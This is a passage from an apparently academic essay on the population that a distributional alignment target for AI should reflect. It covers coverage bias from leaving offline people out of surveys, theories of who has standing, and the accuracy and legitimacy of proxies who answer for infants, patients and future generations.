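|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair or poor health | 14.8% | 38.2% | 15.0% | −3.5 points |
| Current smoking | 15.4% | 19.7% | 15.0% | −0.7 points |
| Binge drinking | 18.6% | 9.0% | 15.0% | +1.4 points |
| Fair or poor health, aged 18–34 | 10.5% | 19.8% | 3.9% | −0.4 points |
| Fair or poor health, aged 75 and over | 20.1% | 35.6% | 49.6% | −7.7 points |

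The gap in health between online and offline people is smaller among those over 75 than among adults as a whole, yet the error from leaving out offline people is more than twice as large, because half of the older group is offline. Offline people smoke more than online people overall, but among adults who did not finish high school they smoke less (22.3% against 30.5%), so a correction based on the national pattern would push that group's figure the wrong way. These findings are about health and habits, and opinions may follow different patterns.

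Other American researchers emphasise how different offline people are. Dutwin and Buskirk (2017), in *A Deep Dive into the Digital Divide*, searched nearly 6,000 variables in 15 national surveys and found 542 non-demographic ones on which online and offline households differed by at least 10%. Many concerned tolerance of other groups, health, community activities and political participation. About 58% of people in online households thought that the benefits of science outweigh its harms, against about 33% in offline ones. Grotophorst, Dutwin and Bilgen (2023), in *Ensuring Coverage of the Non-Internet Population in Probability-Based Panels*, add that offline households are less trusting of politicians and more religious, and that 28% of them own stocks, compared with 71% of internet users. All three work at NORC, a research organisation that runs a panel with offline members, so they have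 a stake in the argument that such panels are needed.

These findings are compatible with Pew's. Grotophorst and colleagues put the offline share of the United States between 7% of adults and 9.7% of households, and at those shares even the 43-point gap in stock ownership produces an error of only 3 to 4 points. Dutwin and Buskirk also measured the error that remains after weighting. They surveyed 1,373 people with internet access and 1,058 without, and compared online-only figures with figures for everyone. On 19 of the questions with large differences between the two groups, the online-only figures were off by 2.2 points on average after standard weighting. An additional weight, which counted online people more heavily if they resembled offline people, cut this to 0.8 points, but it required interviews with offline people to learn who resembled them.

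In Europe, too, the errors are mostly small and shrinking. *Internet Coverage Bias in Web Surveys in Europe* (Gaia, Sala and Respi, 2025) uses face-to-face interviews with people aged 15 and over in 28 countries from 2010 to 2019. Over that decade, the share of people online rose from 69% to 85%, though in 2019 it still ranged from 70% in Romania to 99% in the Netherlands. Limiting the 2019 sample to internet users would have made the average age 8.6% too low and average life satisfaction 1.4% too high, and the average judgement of the national economy would have been off by 0.8%. The paper also cites Australian research by Kocar and Biddle, which found significant differences on more than half of the variables, but the differences were minor on average.

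Getting more people online may not reduce the number missing from web surveys, because some of the missing are already online and do not take part. According to *Are we stepping into the future?*, a working paper on web surveys, respondents are still less representative of the population than internet users in general.

A model can match the share of people giving each answer on every question and still misrepresent how opinions go together. In Pew's online sample, black and white adults were about equally likely to have a job, but in the full sample the white employment rate was 8 points higher. Williams and colleagues found a similar problem in models. Versions trained on each group's posts came closer to that group's shares of answers than versions told to play a member of the group, but they were slightly worse at reproducing which answers tend to occur together. Neither method reproduced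 those combinations well.

Almost all of this evidence comes from rich countries, where few people are offline. Both factors in the formula change in a low-income country. With 68% of people offline, a gap as large as the American one in health would produce an error of about 16 points, compared with 3.5 in the United States. But the gap may well be smaller, because offline people there are the majority and need not be unusually old, poor or isolated. *Assessing trends in non-coverage bias in mobile phone surveys*, one of the few comparisons from such a country, used national household surveys in Tanzania to compare homes that had a mobile phone with all homes. By 2017, regional estimates of mosquito net ownership from the two groups rarely differed by more than 3 points. But far more people have phones than use the internet, and the comparison covered net ownership rather than opinions.

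Opinions about AI may be harder to measure accurately without offline people. The largest errors in Pew's comparison were on technology, and 15 of Dutwin and Buskirk's 542 variables were attitudes towards technology. When developers ask the public how a chatbot should behave, they are asking about a technology that offline people have probably never used. None of these studies asked offline people that question.

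## Should people count if they have expressed no opinion?

A developer can calculate coverage error only after deciding who belongs to the population. That decision is hardest for infants and people not yet born, who have no opinions that a survey could miss.

### Decisions that come before any counting

Seth Baum's *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) examines the idea that an AI system should act on the combined ethical views of society. Baum argues that anyone who builds such a system has to decide whose views count (standing), how to find out what those people think (measurement), and how to combine the results (aggregation). Under a distributional target, the developer settles standing by naming the reference population and measurement by choosing a survey. The target's definition settles aggregation by giving everyone equal weight.

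Each decision can change what the system does. Baum's main example is a self-driving car that learns how fast to travel from its occupants. He cites a finding that driving style can change such cars' energy use per mile by 13%, so the extra pollution affects other people, but the car learns nothing from them. His example for measurement is an environmentalist who likes to drive fast. Software will speed if it copies her driving but slow down if it asks her how she ought to drive. For aggregation, he describes Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which picked up vulgarities from a vocal minority who wrote to it repeatedly. He thinks one vote per person might have worked better.

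Developers must make these decisions themselves, because the process cannot start without them. A vote on who may vote also needs existing voters, and American women first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. Similarly, a developer who surveys the public about whether 16-year-olds should count must first decide whether to ask 16-year-olds. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, adds that counting whoever is alive could reward murder, because someone who killed everyone with rival views would change the target.

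The argument shows that designers must make ethical choices, but they can change their first choice. An electorate can extend the vote to people it excludes, as American men did for women, but until it does, those people depend on the voters' goodwill.

### Opinions and interests

Baum points out that following people's values is different from promoting their interests, because people do not necessarily value what is good for them and may also value other things. Quitting may be in a smoker's interest even if the smoker does not want to quit.

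*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes elicited preferences, which are whatever people report when a developer asks them, from preferences about one's own welfare and from judgements about what is best overall. Suppose a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. That is good evidence of what the users would enjoy, but poor evidence of whether the model should write the stories, because the copyright holders have a claim too.

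A distributional target is made up of elicited answers, so only people who answer can affect it. An infant is part of the population but doesn't change the shares of yes and no answers. A developer could record silence as a separate answer, but if 30% of the population were silent, the model would decline to answer 30% of the time, which wouldn't help the infant.

Counting an interest requires a judgement about what would be good for someone, and a table of percentages can't represent that judgement. Somebody must either turn the interest into an answer or add a rule alongside the percentages. Whether anyone should do this depends on who has standing, which philosophers and AI researchers disagree about.

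### The people who use the model

The simplest position is that a model should reflect its users. They choose the product, read its replies and can say what they think of them. This position does not favour adults, since a fourteen-year-old who uses a chatbot every day would count as much as any other user, even though she would be too young to take part in PRISM or Community Alignment.

However, a model also affects people who never use it, such as those who breathe the air around Baum's speeding cars. Designers call them indirect stakeholders. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) applies the term to AI and discusses whether everyone is a stakeholder once a system is open to the public. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) similarly distinguishes between people who create, deploy, regulate, use or profit from AI and people whom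 it affects, though the groups overlap. Anyone who never goes online can belong only to the second group, so a target built from users' feedback ignores their losses.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer a partial reply. They argue that when a system has little effect on outsiders, little is lost if each party runs its own system for its own goals. That seems right for a model that suggests recipes, but the argument doesn't cover a model that helps a ministry design its benefits system, where many of the people with most to lose may not be users.

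### Everyone affected

If what matters is how a decision affects outsiders, perhaps everyone it affects should have a part in making it. Political philosophers call this the all-affected principle. In *The All Affected Interests Principle*, Warren (2017) traces its appeal to a basic intuition that people should want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives.

Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, defends the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. He rejects the view that democracy simply takes existing communities as given, because on that view nobody could have campaigned for women's votes in the name of democracy. But the principle is itself circular, since whom a decision affects depends on what the voters decide, and that depends on who the voters are. Goodin therefore includes everyone whose interests would probably be affected by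 any possible decision on any possible agenda, which means that ideally everyone in the world would vote on everything.

*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts that Goodin's broad reading is the only coherent one but objects that it defeats the purpose of drawing a boundary around those who should decide. Goodin thinks including too many people does no harm because, if people vote according to their interests, those with nothing at stake will vote at random and their votes will not affect the outcome.

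This may work in an election, but it fails for a distributional target. Suppose a decision affects 70% of the population, and 80% of them say yes. If the other 30% answer at random, half of them yes, the overall share is

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71

"Yes" still wins a vote easily. But because of the random answers, a model trained to match the shares of each answer would now answer "no" 29% of the time instead of 20%.

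The same critique questions whether rights that rest on interests should be equal, since some people have far more at stake than others. In the example of benefit applications, 60% of online adults and 40% of offline adults say yes, which makes 54% overall. If each offline adult has four times as much at stake and counts four times, the share becomes

(0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 4 × 0.4) / (0.7 + 0.3 × 4) = 0.9 / 1.9 ≈ 0.47

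and the majority flips. An ordinary distributional target has no such weights, and the figure of four is invented. In practice somebody would have to estimate the stakes, which is a judgement about interests.

In *Future People, the All Affected Principle* (2007), Tännsjö sets out an apparent refutation of the principle that everyone affected by a decision should take part in it. Political decisions affect future people, who cannot take part, so the principle demands the impossible. Tännsjö also rejects the weaker demand that we include everyone we can, because including only some of the people affected may bias the result in their favour, and it might then be better to include none. This objection has some support, since adding perfect proxies for only one missing group can move a target further from the truth. But it can also move the target closer, so the risk of bias is a reason to check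 the result and does not justify leaving everyone out.

Tännsjö's own solution is to deny that we affect distant future people at all. A major policy changes who meets whom and when couples conceive, so after a few centuries nobody alive would have existed under a different policy. If their lives are worth living, the policy has not made them worse off. Tännsjö still thinks a policy like careless disposal of nuclear waste can be wrong. He concludes that for such decisions, voters should try to find the morally right answer instead of adding up their interests. Even if he is right about people three centuries away, his argument does not apply to a child who is already alive.

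Goodin replies to the impossibility differently. He says the principle requires us to enfranchise all affected interests, which need not mean enfranchising all affected people. People are usually the best judges of their own interests, so enfranchising the interests usually means enfranchising the people. When people cannot act for themselves, as with an underage heir, the law appoints a guardian. For people far in the future, whom no guardian knows or has much reason to care about, Goodin proposes duties that limit what present majorities may do. *Defining the demos* reaches a similar conclusion from the opposite premise. On this view, democracy is about people acting together, so only agents can have a vote, and some bearers of interests are not agents. The remedy is to restrict what a group may decide, much as an individual's freedom does not include injuring others.

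### Everyone subject to the decision

The all-subjected principle, which is narrower than Goodin's, gives a say to everyone who has to obey a decision or is coerced by it. Being bound by a rule gives someone a stronger claim to a voice than being mildly inconvenienced by it. Children would have a claim under this principle, since the law binds them too.

The principle that people should have a say in decisions they are subject to leaves out too many people when applied to AI. A chatbot rarely gives orders, so hardly anyone is subject to it, even if its advice to millions of parents changes how their children grow up. The principle works better when an institution puts its authority behind a model, as when a school requires pupils to use a tutoring program or a benefits office lets a model sort applications. The pupils and applicants are then subject to the model's decisions, even if they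 have never typed a prompt. The principle gives them a say and excludes people who merely dislike the system. It may also include too many people. Goodin mentions tourists, who must obey the local road rules, though few people think they should vote on them.

### Living adults on everyone else's behalf

Children and future people may not need standing of their own, because living adults care about them. Baum thinks excluding children may not be a major problem if their parents are included, because parents invest heavily in their children's success. He worries more about future generations, since people tend to value the future less than the present.

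Even for children, the claim has a gap. Suppose a survey asks whether chatbots should be allowed to show advertisements to children, and that 90% of parents with young children say no, as do 40% of other adults. If such parents make up 30% of adults, the share of no is

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55

The figure includes parents' concern for their children, but only through the parents' own answers. If children are 30% of the population and their parents also answered for them, again with 90% saying no, the share saying no would be 0.7 × 0.55 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 65.5%. Goodin mentions proposals to give parents extra votes for this reason, and suspects that grandparents would be more disinterested. Parents' concern also covers children's interests better than their opinions. Baum notes that young people tend to be more accepting of lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender people, so a chatbot that learned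 only from adults could misjudge young people's opinions even if every adult wished them well.

Concern for descendants also weakens over time. Goodin imagines that everyone has two children and that a new generation arrives every 30 years. After 300 years, or ten generations, a person would have 2^10 = 1,024 descendants in the latest generation (his paper gives 256, the figure for eight generations). Each of them would have just as many ancestors ten generations back. Goodin says nobody can take a personal interest in so many strangers, or feel specially responsible for them when so many others are equally related to them.

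A more ambitious proposal is based on what living people would want under better conditions, rather than on their present opinions. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, should pursue "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown up farther together. Yudkowsky's later summary, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, refers to what "currently existing humans" would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could consider all the arguments and had better self-control. The AI would act to the extent that most of these extrapolated people wanted the same things.

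Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) considers a starting group of only living adults. Bostrom argues that those outside the group would not necessarily lose, because the result would include concern for others if the adults would want that on reflection. The adults' extrapolated wishes could also be used to determine whether to enlarge the group. This is a good answer to Baum's point that someone must settle standing first, since the first decision could be corrected later. But Bostrom concedes that insiders might still do better than outsiders. If the AI acts only where there is broad agreement, an ungenerous minority could block protection for everyone outside the group.

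Critics doubt that the extrapolation would turn out well. Baum points out that designers would have to choose how long people reflect and whether they do so alone or in groups, and that careful reflection can make someone's views worse. His example is the philosopher David Benatar, who reasoned his way to the view that having children is wrong, which implies that humanity should die out. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) rejects the idea that humanity shares a single hidden goal, arguing that people have the particular moralities of their own cultures.

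Even if Bostrom's defence is sound, it cannot support a distributional target, because it relies on what adults would want after full information and long reflection, while a survey records what they say today, usually in reply to questions that never mention children or descendants. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) comes closer to something researchers could measure. It proposes the "will of humanity", meaning people's considered judgements about possible futures, as a target for systems that affect everyone's future, on the grounds that humanity should be able to choose the future it wants. But those judgements come from people alive now, which leaves out many of the people who would live in that future.

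### Principles in place of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject preferences as the target of alignment. They treat preferences as information about what matters, and argue that an AI system should follow norms suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, which all relevant stakeholders should negotiate. In *A Matter of Principle?*, a talk and a paper of the same title written with Geoff Keeling, Gabriel (2025) similarly describes alignment as the fair treatment of claims. In the abstract for the talk, given at the University of Oxford, he says that developers must be able to justify AI systems to the people affected, and that the right target is the principles a fair process produces.

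Aligning AI to negotiated norms suits people without opinions better than any count of answers does. A norm that a tutoring program must not deceive its pupils protects a six-year-old who has never thought about the matter. But the question of who counts returns when people negotiate the norms. A six-year-old will contribute little and an infant nothing, and the adults may trade away protections that neither can defend. Choosing principles over preferences leaves open who decides, because *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) points out that either experts in ethics or the affected public could draw up the principles for an AI system.

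When there is no actual agreement, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would use norms that people would hypothetically agree to. They also think it is easier to agree on norms than on a single ranking of all outcomes. A hypothetical agreement can include an infant, since we can ask whether a norm would be reasonable to reject from the infant's point of view. Somebody else still has to answer that question, though, so a proxy's judgement stands in for the infant's participation. I'd call that a gain only if the judgement has to be public and open to challenge, which a survey percentage never is.

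### Which questions put an interest at stake

People without opinions matter more on some questions than on others. A survey of which music people enjoy can leave out infants without loss, because they have no answer to give and no stake in the result. Offline adults do have tastes, so leaving them out makes the figures inaccurate, but the inaccuracy does them little harm. The same is true of many questions about belief. In a survey on belief in God, a proxy's answer for a newborn would be meaningless, because the newborn has no belief to report.

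When the question is what someone should do, counting only people with opinions leaves out some people who could be harmed by the decision. Moving benefit applications online, spending more on schools or showing advertisements to children would help or harm people who have no view on the matter.

The wording of a question does not always show whether a missing group has an interest in it. "Do vaccines cause autism?" asks for a belief, and a pollster who reports that some adults say yes harms no one. But a model that matched the poll would give some parents the false answer, and their children would bear the consequences. A developer therefore has to consider what the model will do with the answer and whom that will affect before deciding that a missing group has no interest in a question.

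### Three ways in

People whose interests are at stake can be taken into account by surveying them, by using a proxy, or by setting a limit that protects them. Each person's survey answer counts equally. Surveying is the only one of these methods that records people's own opinions, and it leaves the logic of a distributional target intact. It works only for people who can form a view and whom the survey can reach.

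A proxy can answer for someone who cannot reply, but the target then mixes people's own opinions with other people's judgments about what is good for them or what they would think. Baum notes that choosing proxies raises the questions of standing and measurement again, and much depends on what qualifies a proxy to answer.

A limit applies whatever the distribution of opinions, like the rule that a model must mention people who need another way to apply for benefits. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might be able to veto copying even if a majority would enjoy the copied stories. Goodin describes a Commissioner for the Future, who could complain when a government breaches its legally specified duties to future generations. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) proposes a floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, with room for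 pluralism above it. Even extrapolated wishes could not override the floor, so an AI would still not deceive people if it concluded that an idealised humanity would welcome some kindly deception.

A limit can protect someone who has no opinion and no proxy, but it would protect nobody if it gave way whenever most respondents disliked it. It also gives that person no influence over anything it does not cover.

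## What must someone be able to do in order to answer for others?

On matters that no fixed limit covers, absent people can influence the target only if someone answers for them. Usually several people or groups could do so. For offline adults, a developer could ask their grandchildren, a charity for older people, the librarians who help them fill in forms, or the ministry that pays their benefits. These four might disagree, so the developer needs grounds for choosing among them.

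### What makes someone a representative

Political theorists usually start from Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, Pitkin separates several meanings of the word. People can authorise a representative, as voters do in an election, and hold her to account by voting her out. A representative can also resemble the people she represents, or act in their interest. These can occur separately. Voters may elect someone who then neglects them, and an unelected campaigner may serve people well.

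Offline adults could elect a spokesperson and later dismiss her, but infants and people not yet born can do neither. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge argues that voters often cannot control representatives by threatening to dismiss them. She would put more effort into choosing someone who already wants what the represented people want, and then expect that person to explain their decisions. This approach suits infants better than elections do. But an infant cannot judge the explanations, so somebody else must hear them and be able to act on them.

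A proxy who resembles the people they speak for can know things that are hard to learn any other way. Someone who has never used the internet knows what it is like to be told that a form exists only online. Pitkin objected that people should choose representatives for what they do rather than what they look like. Iris Marion Young, another political theorist, pointed out that one person cannot resemble a whole group. Her example is a Latino representative who may speak for straight Latinos at the expense of gay and lesbian ones.

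Pollsters rely on likeness when they weight a sample, because a respondent who counts for more in effect answers, without knowing it, for others whom nobody interviewed. The philosopher Wendy Salkin uses the term "unwitting representatives" for people whom an audience treats as speaking for a group without their knowledge. *Philosopher Wendy Salkin tackles the ethics of speaking for others*, from the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences, gives the example of the only Black person in a room, whom everyone else treats as speaking for all Black people. Salkin thinks an audience should treat someone this way only if, among other conditions, the person probably has the necessary knowledge, is willing, and has or would have the group's authorisation. A 70-year-old who does paid tasks online may well know what other 70-year-olds think about pensions, but she is a poor guide to how those without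 a computer feel about online forms.

Michael Saward treats representation as a claim that someone makes and an audience accepts or rejects. On this view, a charity that no pensioner voted for can still represent pensioners. Saward would ask whether the charity's position connects it to pensioners, whether they accept its claim, and whether it looks independent. A charity that supports online benefit applications but gets most of its money from the company that builds the website would fail the test of independence, even if its connection to pensioners is excellent.

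Alcoff (1991), in *The Problem of Speaking for Others*, raises the more basic question of whether speaking for others is ever valid, particularly when they are less privileged than the speaker. Researchers face this question when they fill in survey answers for people who cannot read. Alcoff's doubt is a good reason to ask people themselves where that is possible. It is a weaker reason to leave infants without a proxy, because the target would then include only adults' answers.

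Future people cannot accept or reject anyone's claim to represent them, so Byskov and Hyams weaken Saward's test in *Who Should Represent Future Generations in Climate Planning?* They would accept a representative if we could reasonably expect future generations to approve of her, were they able to. For climate policy, they require that she has lived with the effects of climate change or similar hazards and is motivated to act for future people. Anyone can claim to be motivated, so they rely on psychological evidence that shared experience produces empathy and that empathy leads people to help. They conclude that communities already harmed by climate change should speak for future generations.

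One objection is that such communities might prefer quick relief funded by debt that later generations would have to repay. Byskov and Hyams reply that many policies help both present communities and later generations, and that empathy would restrain the representatives. This reply is weakest when the two groups' interests conflict, as they do over the debt. The proposal also covers only climate policy. Someone who has lost a house to a flood has no special insight into how future people would want a chatbot to behave.

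Byskov and Hyams also discuss the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's criticism of hypothetical agreement. He argued that saying someone would have agreed to an arrangement adds nothing to saying that it is fair to them. If he is right, a proxy who asks what future people would accept is really asking what is good for them. Byskov and Hyams take no side, but the difference between what people would accept and what is good for them matters a great deal for a distributional target.

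### Two rules for deciding on someone's behalf

Doctors regularly need decisions for patients who cannot make their own. Under substituted judgement, a proxy gives the answer the patient would have given. Under the best-interests standard, the proxy chooses what is best for the patient. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock examine both in *Deciding for Others* (1989). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* bases substituted judgement on respect for autonomy, since others can still follow a patient's own decision if they can reconstruct it. Doctors usually turn to best interests when nobody knows enough about the patient's wishes.

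Political theorists draw a similar distinction between delegates, who follow their constituents' wishes, and trustees, who follow their own judgement. Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that a representative who sacrificed his judgement to their opinion would be betraying them.

A 70-year-old man with severe Alzheimer's disease develops pneumonia. Years ago, he often told his daughter that he would not want antibiotics to keep him alive once he could no longer recognise his family. He does not recognise her now, but he enjoys music and his meals, he is in no pain, and a week of tablets would probably cure him. Given these same facts, the daughter should refuse the antibiotics under substituted judgement but accept them under the best-interests standard.

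Suppose a survey asks "Would you want antibiotics in this situation?" and the daughter answers for her father. If she says no, she is predicting his opinion. She may be wrong, but her prediction can still count as one answer toward a distributional target. If she says yes because treatment would be good for him, she is recommending treatment, and a pollster who recorded that as his answer would attribute to him an opinion he rejected for years.

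The same mistake can distort the figures for a whole group. In the example of benefit applications, 60% of online adults say yes to moving them online, as would 40% of the offline adults who make up the remaining 30% of the population. Proxies who predicted the offline adults' answers perfectly would bring the target to the true figure of 54%. Proxies who followed the best-interests standard might all decide that the change would harm offline people, and all say no. The target would then be

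0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.42

A developer who called this figure the country's opinion would be presenting a recommendation as an opinion. The proxies would also have more influence than the offline adults they answer for, because the proxies all vote the same way while offline adults disagree among themselves. The proxies' recommendation may still be sound, and the developer could openly adopt it as a separate rule, such as requiring the model to mention another way to apply, without changing the percentages.

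A proxy for someone who has never held an opinion, such as an infant, has no earlier view to reconstruct and can use only the best-interests standard.

Even when proxies are told to use substituted judgement, many do not. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made medical decisions for someone else. Five said they would not use a tool that predicted the patient's wishes, because they decided by the patient's best interests. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates, mostly white, educated American women, focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. Proxy answers are therefore likely to mix predictions with recommendations. A survey could reduce the confusion by asking proxies both what the person would say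 and what would be best for the person, and counting only the first answer as an opinion.

### How often proxies predict correctly

Researchers test proxies by describing an imaginary medical situation to a patient who can still answer, and asking a relative or friend to predict the reply. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) reports the combined results of 16 such studies, with 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and proxies. The proxies were right about 68% of the time. Those the patient had chosen did no better than those the law would have appointed, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not make them more accurate. Several studies found that doctors did worse than the proxies.

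Results for people with dementia are similar. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a 2024 review, reports a median agreement of 71%, ranging from 33% to 100%. Two of the small studies it lists, with 50 and 60 pairs, found that surrogates were more accurate after hearing the patient discuss the matter, so the evidence on whether such conversations help is mixed.

*I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people know their partner's end-of-life wishes, using answers to a Swiss household survey from 667 people aged 50 and over whose partners had also taken part. Each person rated how important 11 aspects of the end of life were to their partner, on a four-point scale, and predicted the partner's wishes about three treatments. Depending on the question, 35% to 81% of answers were exactly correct. On choosing where to die, 42% could not even tell whether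 it was important or unimportant to their partner. Yet more than 80% thought they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well. People who said they knew their partner's general wishes very well scored only about 0.7 points higher, out of 11, than those who said they did not. Some couples may have filled in the questionnaire together, so the true accuracy may be lower.

For a hospital patient, what matters is whether the proxy is right about that patient. A distributional target depends on the group's shares, and there two opposite mistakes cancel out. If one proxy wrongly says yes and another wrongly says no, the total number of yes answers is still correct. The error in the share is therefore

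Q − U = (pairs where only the proxy says yes) − (pairs where only the represented person says yes)

where Q is the share of yes among the proxies, U is the share among the people they answer for, and both terms on the right are fractions of all pairs. If 32% of proxies are wrong, the share could be exactly right or off by as much as 32 points.

Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues (2013), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, published enough detail to calculate this error. They interviewed 200 patients who were in an American emergency department for reasons other than stroke, and the companion each patient named as surrogate. The patients imagined having a stroke and chose between two options in each of four scenarios. The surrogates then answered the same questions separately. The usual treatment was a drug that dissolves blood clots. In the standard trial, patients had an equal chance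 of receiving either treatment, while in the adaptive trial, the chances shifted toward whichever treatment was doing better.

| Question | Pairs that agreed | Patients who said yes | Surrogates who said yes | Error in the share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drug instead of no treatment? | 96% | 97.5% | 97.5% | 0 points |
| A procedure to remove the clot instead of the drug? | 87% | 9.5% | 5.5% | −4 points |
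| A standard trial instead of the drug? | 74% | 21.5% | 13.5% | −8 points |
| An adaptive trial instead of the drug? | 49% | 58% | 50% | −8 points |

Surrogates predicted patients' choices no better than a coin toss for the adaptive trial and much more accurately for the standard trial, but in both cases the share of patients they predicted would want the trial was 8 points too low. The gap was the same because, in both trials, wrong predictions of "no" outnumbered wrong predictions of "yes" by 8% of all pairs. If surrogates like these answered for a missing 30% of the population, the target would be off by 2.4 points.

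The errors did not cancel completely because the surrogates were more cautious about research than the patients were. Bryant and colleagues note that other researchers have found the same. In intensive care, the errors may go the other way. Meier and colleagues cite a study from the COVID-19 pandemic in which surrogates tended to choose more aggressive treatment than the patients wanted. A correction that works on one topic could therefore make results worse on another.

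High agreement is also easy to achieve when nearly everyone gives the same answer. Always guessing the majority's choice would have been right 97.5%, 90.5%, 78.5% and 58% of the time on Bryant and colleagues' four questions, beating the surrogates on each. Shalowitz and colleagues tested a rule based on what most Americans want. It predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance that they will be able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. In the scenarios that allowed a comparison, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%.

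A rule like this can help a doctor who knows nothing about the patient's wishes, but it would ruin a distributional target. On the standard trial, always guessing the majority's choice is right more often than the surrogates were, but it estimates the share of yes answers at 0% when the true share is 21.5%. Shalowitz and colleagues mention a survey in which 75% of adults would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery, and their rule assigns that view to everyone. A developer who tests proxies therefore needs to compare the estimated shares with the true ones, because a method can guess most individuals correctly and still leave out a minority's view.

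These studies test people who know each other well, often married couples. A proxy who answers for thousands of strangers will probably be wrong about individuals more often, and none of this research shows whether the mistakes would cancel out across the group.

### Public bodies that speak for absent people

Some countries have given an official the job of speaking for future generations. Byskov and Hyams list Hungary's ombudsman, Israel's commission, New Zealand's environmental commissioner and Wales's commissioner. They describe the powers of such bodies as "significantly limited".

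A 2015 law created Wales's Future Generations Commissioner, who advises public bodies, reviews how well they consider the long term and makes recommendations. The bodies must reply publicly, but they can decline a recommendation if they give reasons. The commissioner publicly opposed a planned motorway near Newport, and the Welsh government dropped it in 2019, citing its cost and environmental damage. It is hard to say how much the commissioner's opposition contributed.

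The Israeli and Hungarian bodies fared worse. Israel's parliament set up its commission in 2001, with the right to obtain information from the government and comment on bills. The first commissioner's term ended in 2006, nobody replaced him, and parliament later abolished the post. Hungary's ombudsman took office in 2008 and investigated complaints about environmental harm. In 2012, a reorganisation made the post a deputy position under the general ombudsman for human rights. In both countries, living politicians could weaken or abolish the post, and the people it represented could not object.

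Baumann (2020), in *Representing future generations in the political process*, argues that institutions of this kind often have little power. He compares them with Germany's 2002 decision to make animal protection a constitutional goal, which he says changed little. He also doubts that governments will create strong institutions, because people who care about the future may not need a special body and people who don't are unlikely to agree to one. This overlooks people who care a little about the future but forget it when other matters are more urgent. An official who must be answered in public can help in that case.

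Baumann also worries that anyone can claim their own policies serve future generations, because nobody knows exactly what those generations will want. Ministers, journalists and opponents can dispute a commissioner's claims. But if a developer made the commissioner's views part of a training target, those views would directly affect the model's answers, and most users would never learn where they came from.

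### Requirements for a proxy

Anyone who uses a proxy should be able to say how it was chosen, which rule it follows, what it knows, what conflicts of interest it has, how others can check it, who can remove it and how much power it has. The table applies these requirements to a family surrogate in a hospital, a commissioner for future generations, and a survey respondent whose answers receive extra weight because few people like her took part.

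| Requirement | Family surrogate | Commissioner | Weighted respondent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | The patient or the law | The government or parliament of the day | A recruiter |
| Rule | Officially substituted judgement, in practice often best interests | Mostly best interests | Neither; she gives her own opinion |
| Knowledge | The patient's life, and some of the patient's wishes | Research and policy | Her own life |
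| Conflicts of interest | Her own wishes, grief, sometimes money | Depends on living politicians for the post and its budget | Payment from the organisers |
| Check | The patient's answers to imagined situations, given beforehand | Public debate, but no answers from the people represented | Interviews with the people she stands for |
| Removal | The patient, while still able, or a court | Living politicians | The organisers |
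| Power | Usually the decision itself | A voice | A vote, often worth more than one |

A proxy can have a conflict of interest without being dishonest. Meier and colleagues note that surrogates often project their own preferences onto the patient. A researcher can check for this by asking proxies for their own opinions as well as their predictions. If a grandson's predictions for his grandmother match his own views more closely than hers, the researcher is in effect counting his opinions twice.

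Proxies are easiest to check on the questions where they are least needed. Interviews with a random sample of about 400 offline adults would measure the share who would answer yes to a question to within about 5 points. A developer could then put those answers into the target instead of the proxies' answers, so proxies would be useful only on questions that the interviews left out.

Infants cannot be interviewed now, but they will be able to judge today's decisions when they are older. Baumann describes a proposal by the AI researcher Paul Christiano to survey people every year about whether policies from 10, 20 or 30 years earlier were mistakes, and to let people bet on the results in advance. The odds would give an early estimate of the results, and the later survey would show whether the estimate was right. A proxy who claimed to know what today's infants will think could be tested the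 same way, although by then the model would be long out of use.

The political theorist Suzanne Dovi distinguishes between being present when a decision is made, having a voice in it and having a vote. A proxy might also have a veto, which would let it block a decision everyone else supports. In a distributional target, every counted answer is a vote, so a proxy should have a vote only if it predicts opinions and someone has compared its predicted answer shares with real answers from the group. A proxy that recommends what is best for people can do its job with a voice, by arguing publicly for a rule that the developer must either adopt or give reasons for rejecting.

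A veto is harder to justify because a proxy who misjudges people's interests could override everyone, including the people the proxy is meant to protect. A veto is safest when it covers only a few harms that the developer has named in advance, such as dangerous advice to parents about an infant's medicine. The proxy then decides only whether an answer would cause one of those harms. In the medicine example, a doctor can check this without knowing the infant's opinions.

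## What would it take to include adults who are offline, cannot read or speak a language with little data?

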